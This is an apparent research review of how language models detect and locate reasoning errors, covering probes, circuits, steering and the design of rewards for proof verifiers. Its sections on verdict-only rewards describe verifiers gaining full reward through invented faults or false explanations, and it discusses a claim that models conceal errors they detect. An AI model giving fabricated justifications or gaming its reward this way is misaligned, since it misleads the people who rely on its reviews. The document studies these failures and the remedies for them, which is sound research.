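
Ordinary probes can have trouble detecting errors in individual steps. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested probes on steps written by Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.56 on arithmetic and school word problems. These probes used activations averaged over each step, not those at one well-chosen position.

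Zhao and colleagues did better by mapping which internal features influenced the model's output at each step. A classifier trained on the structure of these maps scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the word problems. To catch 95 percent of wrong steps, it would also flag 37 percent of correct steps in arithmetic and 80 percent in word problems, so the first flagged step would often be a false alarm.

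### A signal that comes before the mistake

Other probes predict whether a whole solution will fail. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B solve competition problems and recorded its activations at the end of each solution. Their probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

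The model's average confidence was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones, on a five-point scale. In 65 percent of the wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe's error score was above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues call these solutions unfaithful, because the model expressed confidence while its activations indicated an error. The 65 percent figure would be more informative alongside the share of correct solutions that met the same two criteria, since the model was usually confident either way.

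The probe still scored 0.79 when given activations from only the first step, which the paper says comes before any error appears in the text. A classifier given only the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them.

But if a solution goes wrong at step 6, the activations at step 1 can at most show that an error is likely, not locate it, because it hasn't happened yet. The probe may be detecting that the problem is hard or that the model has chosen a poor approach. The activations also depend on the question, which the word classifier wasn't given, so the question's difficulty could explain much of the difference between 0.79 and 0.59.

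Probes can predict whether a model will succeed from its activations on the question alone, before it writes an answer. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) showed this for trivia and other factual questions. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on task length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) finds that probes predict how difficult a problem is for people better than they predict how often the model will solve it.

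Reading the rest of the solution also added very little in Yuan and colleagues' data. On a smaller set of 89 solutions, the probe scored 0.79 at the first step and 0.80 at the end. A probe that responds to mistakes should improve once the solution contains them. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, the scores of right and wrong solutions moved further apart as the solutions went on, so its probe may partly reflect errors as they occur.

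The fairest test compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty constant. Yuan and colleagues did this on 13 to 24 problems per model. Wrong attempts still got higher error scores on average, by 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-3B. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, well below the 0.95 across different problems.

The researchers also tried using the probe to choose among solutions, and the results support the same conclusion. The model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest error score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

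| Model | Random choice | Lowest error score | Majority vote | Any of the 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

The probe did little better than chance, probably because all 12 solutions are for the same problem and so have the same difficulty. A probe that reliably recognized errors would have produced values close to those in the last column.

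Three other interventions also failed to give a clear benefit:

- **Steering.** Subtracting the probe's "error" direction from the activations changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points.
- **Retrying.** Having the model revise every solution cost 3 points. Revising only the solutions that were really wrong gained 1 point.
- **Patching.** Blending in activations from a correct solution in equal parts reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65 percent to zero.

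Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. The patching result is weak evidence for this, because activations from a different text may disrupt the model whether or not the signal is causal. One patching test on few problems also suggests that the signal may be causal, because subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent.

#### The same activations, tested for location

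Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested both tasks on two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To locate errors, they looked for the step at which a solution became unrecoverable. They had the model continue each wrong solution several times from many points and found the point after which the continuations almost never reached the right answer. This step isn't always the first error, because a reasoning model can correct an earlier mistake.

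For both models, a probe detected wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used only text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77, so the activations added only a little.

The baseline for location was a rule that uses only the number of steps and always picks a point late in the solution. On 2,289 solutions by the smaller model, a probe trained to find the critical step failed to beat this rule in all ten runs. An average of five probes beat it in one of two versions. The test on the larger model was less direct. It used a probe trained to estimate the chance of recovery, which did worse than the rule.

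Subhnil and colleagues leave open the possibility that the activations encode the error's location. Their reference labels come from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, and they think the labels may be too noisy for even a good probe to score well. In addition, for about half of the solutions, the activations recorded for the last step came from an earlier one. Even so, the result shows that a probe can detect failure fairly well and still be useless for locating the error.

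### Separate circuits for calculating and checking

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, looked for the circuits that small models use to check a sum. Four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters read short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and judged them valid or invalid. The researchers used a faster approximation of activation patching and found that less than 0.1 percent of the connections in each network were enough to reproduce these judgments.

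All four models relied on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These are attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another, and they respond when the number in the equation matches the number in the final sentence. If both are the same wrong number, such as 16, the model tends to accept the solution. Qwen2.5-1.5B could always work out the sum itself, but when a solution with this kind of error was paired with a correct one, it judged both solutions correctly in only 12 percent of pairs.

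The reason seems to be that the models finished the check before the correct result was available. They compared the numbers in their middle layers but computed the sum mainly in higher layers, and a probe could read the correct result only from those higher layers.

To test this explanation, the researchers took the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. This made information about the correct sum available from the start. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 points, with no marked loss on errors the model could already detect. The other models showed a similar trend.

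The models in these experiments gave only verdicts, so the results explain why a model misses an error but not why it puts one in the wrong place. But the mechanism suggests how a judge could detect an error without locating it. In both "5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples" and "5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples", the equation's result doesn't match the answer, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the circuits for the two cases overlapped heavily. As in the pens problem when only step 2 changes, the mismatch is enough to reject the solution but doesn't show which number is wrong. Asking the models to name the wrong number would show whether they have this difficulty.

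The finding may matter less for reasoning models. Once a model has written "5 + 8 is 13" in its own working, the correct result is part of the text and available from the first layer. Writing the sum out would then have much the same effect as the intervention, which could be one reason reasoning models improved so much at locating arithmetic errors.

Circuits found from a model's successes also don't necessarily explain its failures. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, chooses between two names. In one standard test, the circuits reproduced at least 97 percent of the model's correct choices but only 11 to 42 percent of its errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues also identified their circuits from solutions that the models had judged correctly. But they then changed the models' behaviour on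 errors that the models had missed, which makes their case stronger than the circuits alone would.

### When the model reads someone else's solution

Most of these probes measure a model's activity while it solves a problem, whereas a judge reads an existing solution. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, came closer to judging by planting a wrong answer in an earlier step of a short arithmetic problem and having models continue from it. Probes distinguished the corrupted versions from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Problem difficulty can't explain this, because every problem appeared in both versions. But the probes' scores didn't predict whether the planted error would make the model's final answer wrong.

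Even this near-perfect detection may not come from checking the sum. Most of the signal appeared in the first layer, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues' models computed sums in much later layers. The probe may have responded partly to numbers that looked out of place, although it also detected types of error that weren't in its training data. The main test always put the error in the first answer, so it couldn't measure how well the probe locates errors.

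Plausibility can also mislead researchers who study verdicts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" whenever it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.96, but much of that signal came from the conclusion alone, which isn't enough to determine whether it follows from the premises.

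In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) directly tested whether a model's activations can be used to locate errors. They ran ProcessBench solutions through a model and scored its activations at each step. The table's two columns show how well each method ranked wrong steps above correct ones and how often it correctly identified the first error.

| Method | Ranking of steps, AUROC | First-error accuracy |
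|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.68 | 24.4% |
| Trained network reading every step | 0.75 | 34.4% |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 0.57 | 46.3% |

The trained network ranked the steps best, but it was worse at finding the first error than a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word. That measure ranked the steps barely better than guessing, so its higher accuracy at finding the first error may come largely from leaving correct solutions unflagged. When Alvarez and Baheri trained the network on one model's activations and used it on another's, its AUROC fell to between 0.33 and 0.59.

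The most useful result for judges comes from changing activations as well as reading them. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers that write one paragraph about each step of a solution. They suspected that a verifier is already inclined to accept or reject a step before it writes the paragraph. To test this, they had verifiers judge each wrong solution 16 times and kept the solutions that the verifier accepted in some runs and in which it correctly located the error in others. They then compared the verifier's activations in these two groups of runs, just before it wrote the paragraph on the wrong step.

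The average difference gave a direction from acceptance to rejection. Adding this direction to the activations of Qwen3-8B made the model accept up to a third fewer wrong solutions to the competition problems in ProcessBench. It could also improve the model's explanations. For example, the model had accepted a solution that simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44. With the direction added, it rejected the step and gave the correct result, *x* + 59.

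Applying the change everywhere also made the verifier reject more correct solutions. A refined version therefore uses a probe to predict whether a solution is correct, then makes the verifier stricter or more lenient accordingly. With this version, FARE-20B, a model trained as a judge, located 37.3 percent of the errors in Hard2Verify, up from 28.5 percent, and accepted 81.0 percent of the correct solutions, up from 76.2 percent.

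The verifier located errors better after steering, so it was able to find some that it had originally missed. The improvement doesn't prove that the activations already contained the errors' locations, because a stricter verifier may carry out a calculation that it would otherwise have skipped.

### Separating "wrong" from "where"

A controlled experiment would change only the error's location and keep the verdict the same. Researchers could make two wrong copies of each correct solution, with similar errors in different steps. One copy of the pens solution might have 96 × 3 = 278 in step 2, and the other might have an incorrect subtraction in step 4. Researchers would also need correct copies with harmless changes in the same places, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting an edit.

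A judge would read each copy. Before it wrote anything, one probe would use its activations to predict whether the solution was wrong, and another would use them to predict which step was wrong. Both probes would need to be tested on new problems and unfamiliar types of error, and compared with classifiers that see only the text. If the first probe succeeded and the second did no better than guessing, the activations would contain evidence of an error, but not its location in a form the probe could read. If the second probe found the right step but the judge named another, the activations would contain the error's location, but the judge would not have used it.

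Patching could then test whether the judge uses this information. Researchers would copy activations from the run with the error in step 2 into the run with the error in step 4. If the verdict stayed "wrong" but the judge now named step 2, those activations would contain the location that the judge reports. Goel and colleagues have much of the material for this test, because their collection includes matched versions of the same problem with errors at different steps. They leave locating the corrupted step to future work.

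## Correct verdicts supported by false explanations

A third proposed cause of the gap is that training often rewards verifiers only for correct verdicts. A correct verdict with a false explanation then receives the same reward as one with a true explanation, so nothing in the training favours finding the real error.

### The discriminator-critique gap

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared how well models recognize a flawed answer with how well they explain what is wrong with it. They trained five OpenAI models of different strengths to write short summaries on a given topic, to judge whether a summary has a flaw (discrimination), and to describe a flaw (critique). Each model learned all the tasks together, so anything it could use to reach a verdict was also available for writing a critique.

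To put the two abilities on one scale, they used each to choose between two answers that a model had written to the same question:

- **Discrimination.** They kept the answer to which the model gave the lower probability of being flawed.
- **Critique.** The model wrote a critique of each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. They kept the answer with the less serious flaw.

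The discriminator-critique gap is the quality of the answers chosen by discrimination minus the quality of those chosen by critique. One measure of quality is how often the chosen answer beats a random one. Choosing at random gives 50 percent, and always choosing the better of two answers gives 75 percent. If discrimination reached 65 percent and critique 60 percent, the gap would be 5 points. This gap can't be compared directly with the share of wrong solutions rejected without a true explanation, because the two measure different things.

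On summaries the gap was positive and stayed about constant as the models got stronger. Saunders and colleagues also tried artificial tasks for which a program could supply the right answers. The gap was positive for 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and a critique names a clause that fails. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading-comprehension questions, meaning that critiques picked better answers than verdicts did. The gap may have shrunk with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but on reading comprehension the trend was the opposite.

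The scoring probably explains the reversals. For 505579 + 900050 = 1505629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. A model that isn't sure can guess a digit, and the program throws out false guesses, so bad critiques don't lower the score. The model gets no such help with discrimination. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the gap would turn positive if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they didn't test this on those tasks.

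They conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into words, which is one reading of a positive gap. They also point out that a discriminator might recognize who wrote a summary by its style and have learned that some people's summaries are worse. Its verdicts would then often be right even though it had no knowledge of the flaw to put into words.

These models learned both tasks by imitating human examples, not from a reward for correct verdicts, so verdict-only rewards can't be the sole cause of the gap. Such rewards could still widen it or keep it from closing.

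### Explanations checked by hand

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) examines the explanations that models give for their verdicts. Its test, ReaLMistake, has 900 GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B responses that experts marked as right or wrong. In one of the three tasks, the responding model had to write a mathematical word problem that met a list of requirements and then solve it. Five models judged the responses and had to explain each verdict. Kamoi and colleagues classified the explanations for 20 GPT-4 responses from each task.

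GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus explained their verdicts fairly well but still made mistakes, especially on the word problems. The three open models more often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right. The paper prints all five judges' replies to three flawed responses. By its own marking, seven of the 15 verdicts are right, but six of those come with wrong reasoning and one with incomplete reasoning. These replies are illustrations rather than a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often correct verdicts have faulty explanations.

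One reply shows a right verdict resting on an invented error. GPT-4 had written a problem about a runner who covers 12.8 kilometres an hour for 2.5 hours, and correctly got 32 kilometres. The real fault was that the problem ignored some of the requirements, for example that it involve relative speed. Llama 2 70B rejected the response because 12.8 × 2.5 supposedly comes to 3,200 metres, or 3.2 kilometres. (The paper lists this verdict as wrong, although it matches the experts' label. If that is a slip, seven of eight right verdicts had wrong reasoning.)

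The marking was also strict. Another response wrongly claimed that some evidence confirmed a rugby player's birthplace, and it ended with the wrong conclusion. Claude 3 Opus correctly objected to the conclusion but accepted the claim about the birthplace. Kamoi and colleagues classed its reasoning as wrong, even though it had identified one real fault. All of these judges date from early 2024 or before, so the examples are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

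### How an invented fault earns full reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn high rewards. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a verifier for natural-language proofs, but the first reward had a loophole.

They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap 0. The verifier writes a review of a proof and then gives its own score. If *s* is the experts' score and *s′* the verifier's, the reward is

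reward = *R*(format) × *R*(score), where *R*(score) = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

The format reward is 1 if the review contains set phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on what the review says about the proof.

Take a short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

1. An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, so the sum is (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1).
2. This equals 4*k* + 2.
3. 4*k* + 2 = 2(2*k* + 1), which is even.

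Step 1 uses the same *k* for both numbers, so the proof covers only the case in which they are equal. Suppose the experts score the proof 0. A verifier that points out the shared *k* and gives 0 earns the full reward of 1. A verifier that gives 0 because it wrongly corrects 2(2*k* + 1) to 4*k* + 1 also earns 1. A verifier that finds the shared *k* but treats it as a minor error gives 0.5 and earns only 0.5, less than the verifier that made up an error.

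The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because a verifier that invents a fault in a correct proof and marks the proof down loses reward.

### Meta-verification

Shao and colleagues' remedy is to review the reviews, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated a set of the verifier's reviews as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings. The verifier's reward then became

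reward = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta),

where *R*(meta) is the meta-verifier's rating of the review. Under the printed rules, a review gets 0 if every fault it claims is false. It gets 0.5 if only some are false, or if its score doesn't fit the faults it found. Otherwise it gets 1. Applied to the proof about odd numbers, with a format reward of 1 throughout, the rules give:

| What the review says | Score given | Score reward | Meta rating | Product |
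|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers share the same *k* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2(2*k* + 1) is 4*k* + 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The shared *k* is a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The proof has no faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the rules, under which the meta-verifier assesses only the faults that a review claims and ignores any that it missed. A review that reports no faults in a bad proof therefore gets the top rating from the meta-verifier, and only the score reward penalizes it. The product also doesn't require a review to identify the first error, only a real fault serious enough to justify the score.

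On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. A test of verdicts alone would not have shown this change.

However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had pushed the verifier to write reviews that the meta-verifier would rate highly. Some of the rise could reflect reviews that match the meta-verifier's tendencies. New ratings by experts would be a better test. The average also includes reviews that claim no faults, which nearly always receive a rating of 1. If half the reviews claimed no faults, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92, so the original problem may have been worse than 0.85 suggests.

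The meta-verifier has the same loophole, because Shao and colleagues rewarded it for matching the experts' ratings and not for its reasons. This probably matters less, since the verifier's training uses the meta-verifier's rating but not its reasons.

*CAPE* (2025) uses the same three-part product and reports that its verifiers invented faults 19 percent of the time without meta-verification and 4 percent of the time with it. Its procedure also deletes any fault that the meta-verifier doesn't confirm, so part of the improvement may come from filtering the reviews rather than from writing better ones.

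#### Labelling proofs without people

Meta-verification can also improve verdicts, because it lets a few good reviews overrule many careless ones. As their prover got better, its errors became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent reviews of a proof.
2. For each review that reports a fault, the model makes *m* separate checks of whether the fault is real. The review counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
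3. If at least *k* of the reviews with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no review has a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose a single review finds a subtle fatal error only 20 percent of the time, and that the checks are reliable. With 16 reviews and *k* = 2, the procedure correctly gives the proof a 0 about 86 percent of the time, sets it aside 11 percent of the time, and wrongly labels it correct 3 percent of the time. A majority vote on the 16 verdicts would almost always accept the proof.

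This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no agreement rate. The arithmetic above holds only if the reviews fail independently. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error, every review will miss it, and the proof will enter the next round of training labelled as correct.

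### Rewarding the location or the explanation

When a proof's errors have been recorded, a reward can check a review against them. Kong and colleagues did this when they trained their verifier on proofs like those in AdvancedMathBench. Their reward rates each review on a four-level scale, based partly on how many of the recorded errors it covers, so unlike Shao and colleagues' reward, it can penalize a review for missing an error. The method needs far more expert work, with about 2,000 annotated proofs. Most of those proofs were wrong, which would have taught the verifier to reject proofs too readily, so Kong and colleagues had models correct some of them and added about 1,200 of the corrected versions.

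*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, to label each step of an AI agent's work as correct or incorrect. The reward has to give partial credit, because rewarding only perfect labeling would give Scout almost nothing to learn from. A verifier that labels 95 percent of steps correctly would get every label right in about one 30-step record in five, and in fewer than one 100-step record in a hundred. The reward depends only on the labels, so it doesn't check Scout's explanations. Gemini 3 Flash wrote Scout's training examples after seeing the correct labels, so it could have given false reasons for them.

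Training a verifier to locate errors need not make its verdicts less accurate. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies verifiers that check translations of problems into formal language. A model trained half on verdicts and half on error locations did as well on each task as the best model trained for that task alone.

The strictest reward credits a verdict only if it comes with support that a program can check. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the model says whether a statement follows from given facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. In one version, either verdict earns 1 if it comes with a valid proof or refutation, and 0 otherwise. Other versions give a reward of *b* for claiming without proof that a statement follows, so a model that can't find a proof can still earn *b* by bluffing. An invented fault can't pass a check like this, but ordinary written proofs have no such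 checker.

### Twelve different questions about one proof

All these methods retrain the verifier, but Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They tested four open models and two frontier models on human-graded olympiad-level proofs. The open models came within about 10 points of the frontier models on balanced accuracy, and most of the difference came from accepting flawed proofs. They read the reviews and found that the judge often repeated the proof's bad reasoning and approved it, or filled in a missing argument and then accepted the proof as if it had included that argument.

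To see whether the models could find these errors at all, they had GPT-5 Mini record the error in each of 140 wrong proofs, with a reference proof and marking scheme to help it, and inspected 15 of its notes. Claude Code, a programming agent, then searched for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120b to the recorded errors. It arrived at 12, and for all but three of the 140 proofs, at least one of them produced a review that named the right error. (The paper's introduction puts the number missed at five.)

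Half of the 12 prompts tell the judge to quote from the proof, usually the faulty passage. One has it work through the whole proof, quoting a few sentences at a time and then analysing them. Another makes use of a common failure by having the judge try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs specific changes. No prompt was enough on its own, and the harshest found 108 of the errors.

With the same prompts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b detected 137 of the errors and Qwen3.5-35B detected 90. About 85 percent of the detected errors matched the recorded ones. The rest may be false explanations or real errors that GPT-5 Mini hadn't recorded.

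These prompts also rejected up to 37 percent of correct proofs, so Naik and colleagues ran a second search, this time for accurate verdicts. The resulting method calls the model 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialized prompts. One of the seven is for finding the first bad step, and another is for checking that each theorem's conditions hold. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. The final prompts no longer require a quotation.

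The paper reports gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency, the share of proofs that get the same verdict in three separate runs. On one of the three collections, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5 to 85.2 percent, a gain of 9.7 points, which is slightly above the stated maximum. The variety of prompts seems to matter. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well than using different prompts, and merging all the prompts into a single long one was hardly better than the original. This may be why Kamoi and colleagues saw no benefit from voting, since their four prompts differed only in wording and option order.

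However, the final results score only verdicts. Five rejections are enough to fail a proof, whether they all cite the same real gap or each cites a different imaginary one. Naik and colleagues could have checked the rejections against GPT-5 Mini's notes, as they did in the first search. A stricter rule would fail a proof only when several calls identify the same fault, which would also give the proof's author a single diagnosis instead of a dozen reviews.

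Requiring a model to name a specific fault also affects its verdicts, and the effect depends on how the prompt handles doubtful cases. Naik and colleagues' harshest prompt tells the model to reject a proof over any doubt about any step. The prompt in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead tells it to reject a solution only for a specific error that changes the answer, and to accept the solution if the suspected error is ambiguous. This should reduce invented faults, but by design it also lets incomplete proofs through.

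### When a verdict is enough

Saunders and colleagues raise an objection to their own work: poor explanations may not matter if a discriminator's verdicts are accurate, so developers could train on the verdicts and ignore the critiques. They answer that developers would have little idea how such a system would behave on unfamiliar material. They also expect that when the true outcome is slow or expensive to observe, developers would be tempted to train on a convenient substitute.

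NVIDIA's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how well a system can do when it selects proofs by verdict alone. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained their prover with mostly the same rewards as Shao and colleagues, but dropped the reward for reviewing its own proof accurately. They collected 48 scores for each finalist proof and submitted the one with the highest average, without using the written reviews. The system got 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal.

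But the same system used explanations elsewhere. When no proof passed, it gave the models up to eight written critiques of a promising attempt and had them revise it. One of its three models had also trained on about 52,000 examples of evaluating reviews. So the medal shows only that a prover can choose among finished proofs without diagnosis, not that it can do without diagnosis entirely.

The verdicts also had errors that more votes wouldn't have fixed. The official graders gave the submitted proofs for problems 3 and 6 one point each, but the system's verifier and a separate jury of models had both scored them too high, by about two points in total. Moshkov and colleagues think the models share a blind spot. Nobody can tell such a proof from a good one by its score alone, but a written review at least gives an expert something to check.

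People can benefit from explanations that are only sometimes right. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which had a well-hidden flaw planted in them. Participants found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time when they had up to eight model-written critiques, compared with 27 percent without them. The share of their objections that were valid barely changed (71 percent with critiques and 73 percent without), so the false critiques did little harm. But those summaries were easy to check against the source, and a false objection to an olympiad proof can take much longer to dismiss.

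A program that acts on a diagnosis has no such filter. In *STRIDE* (2026), a verifier comments on every step of a solution, and the model starts again from the first step reported as faulty. If that step comes after the real error, the model keeps the error and builds on it again.
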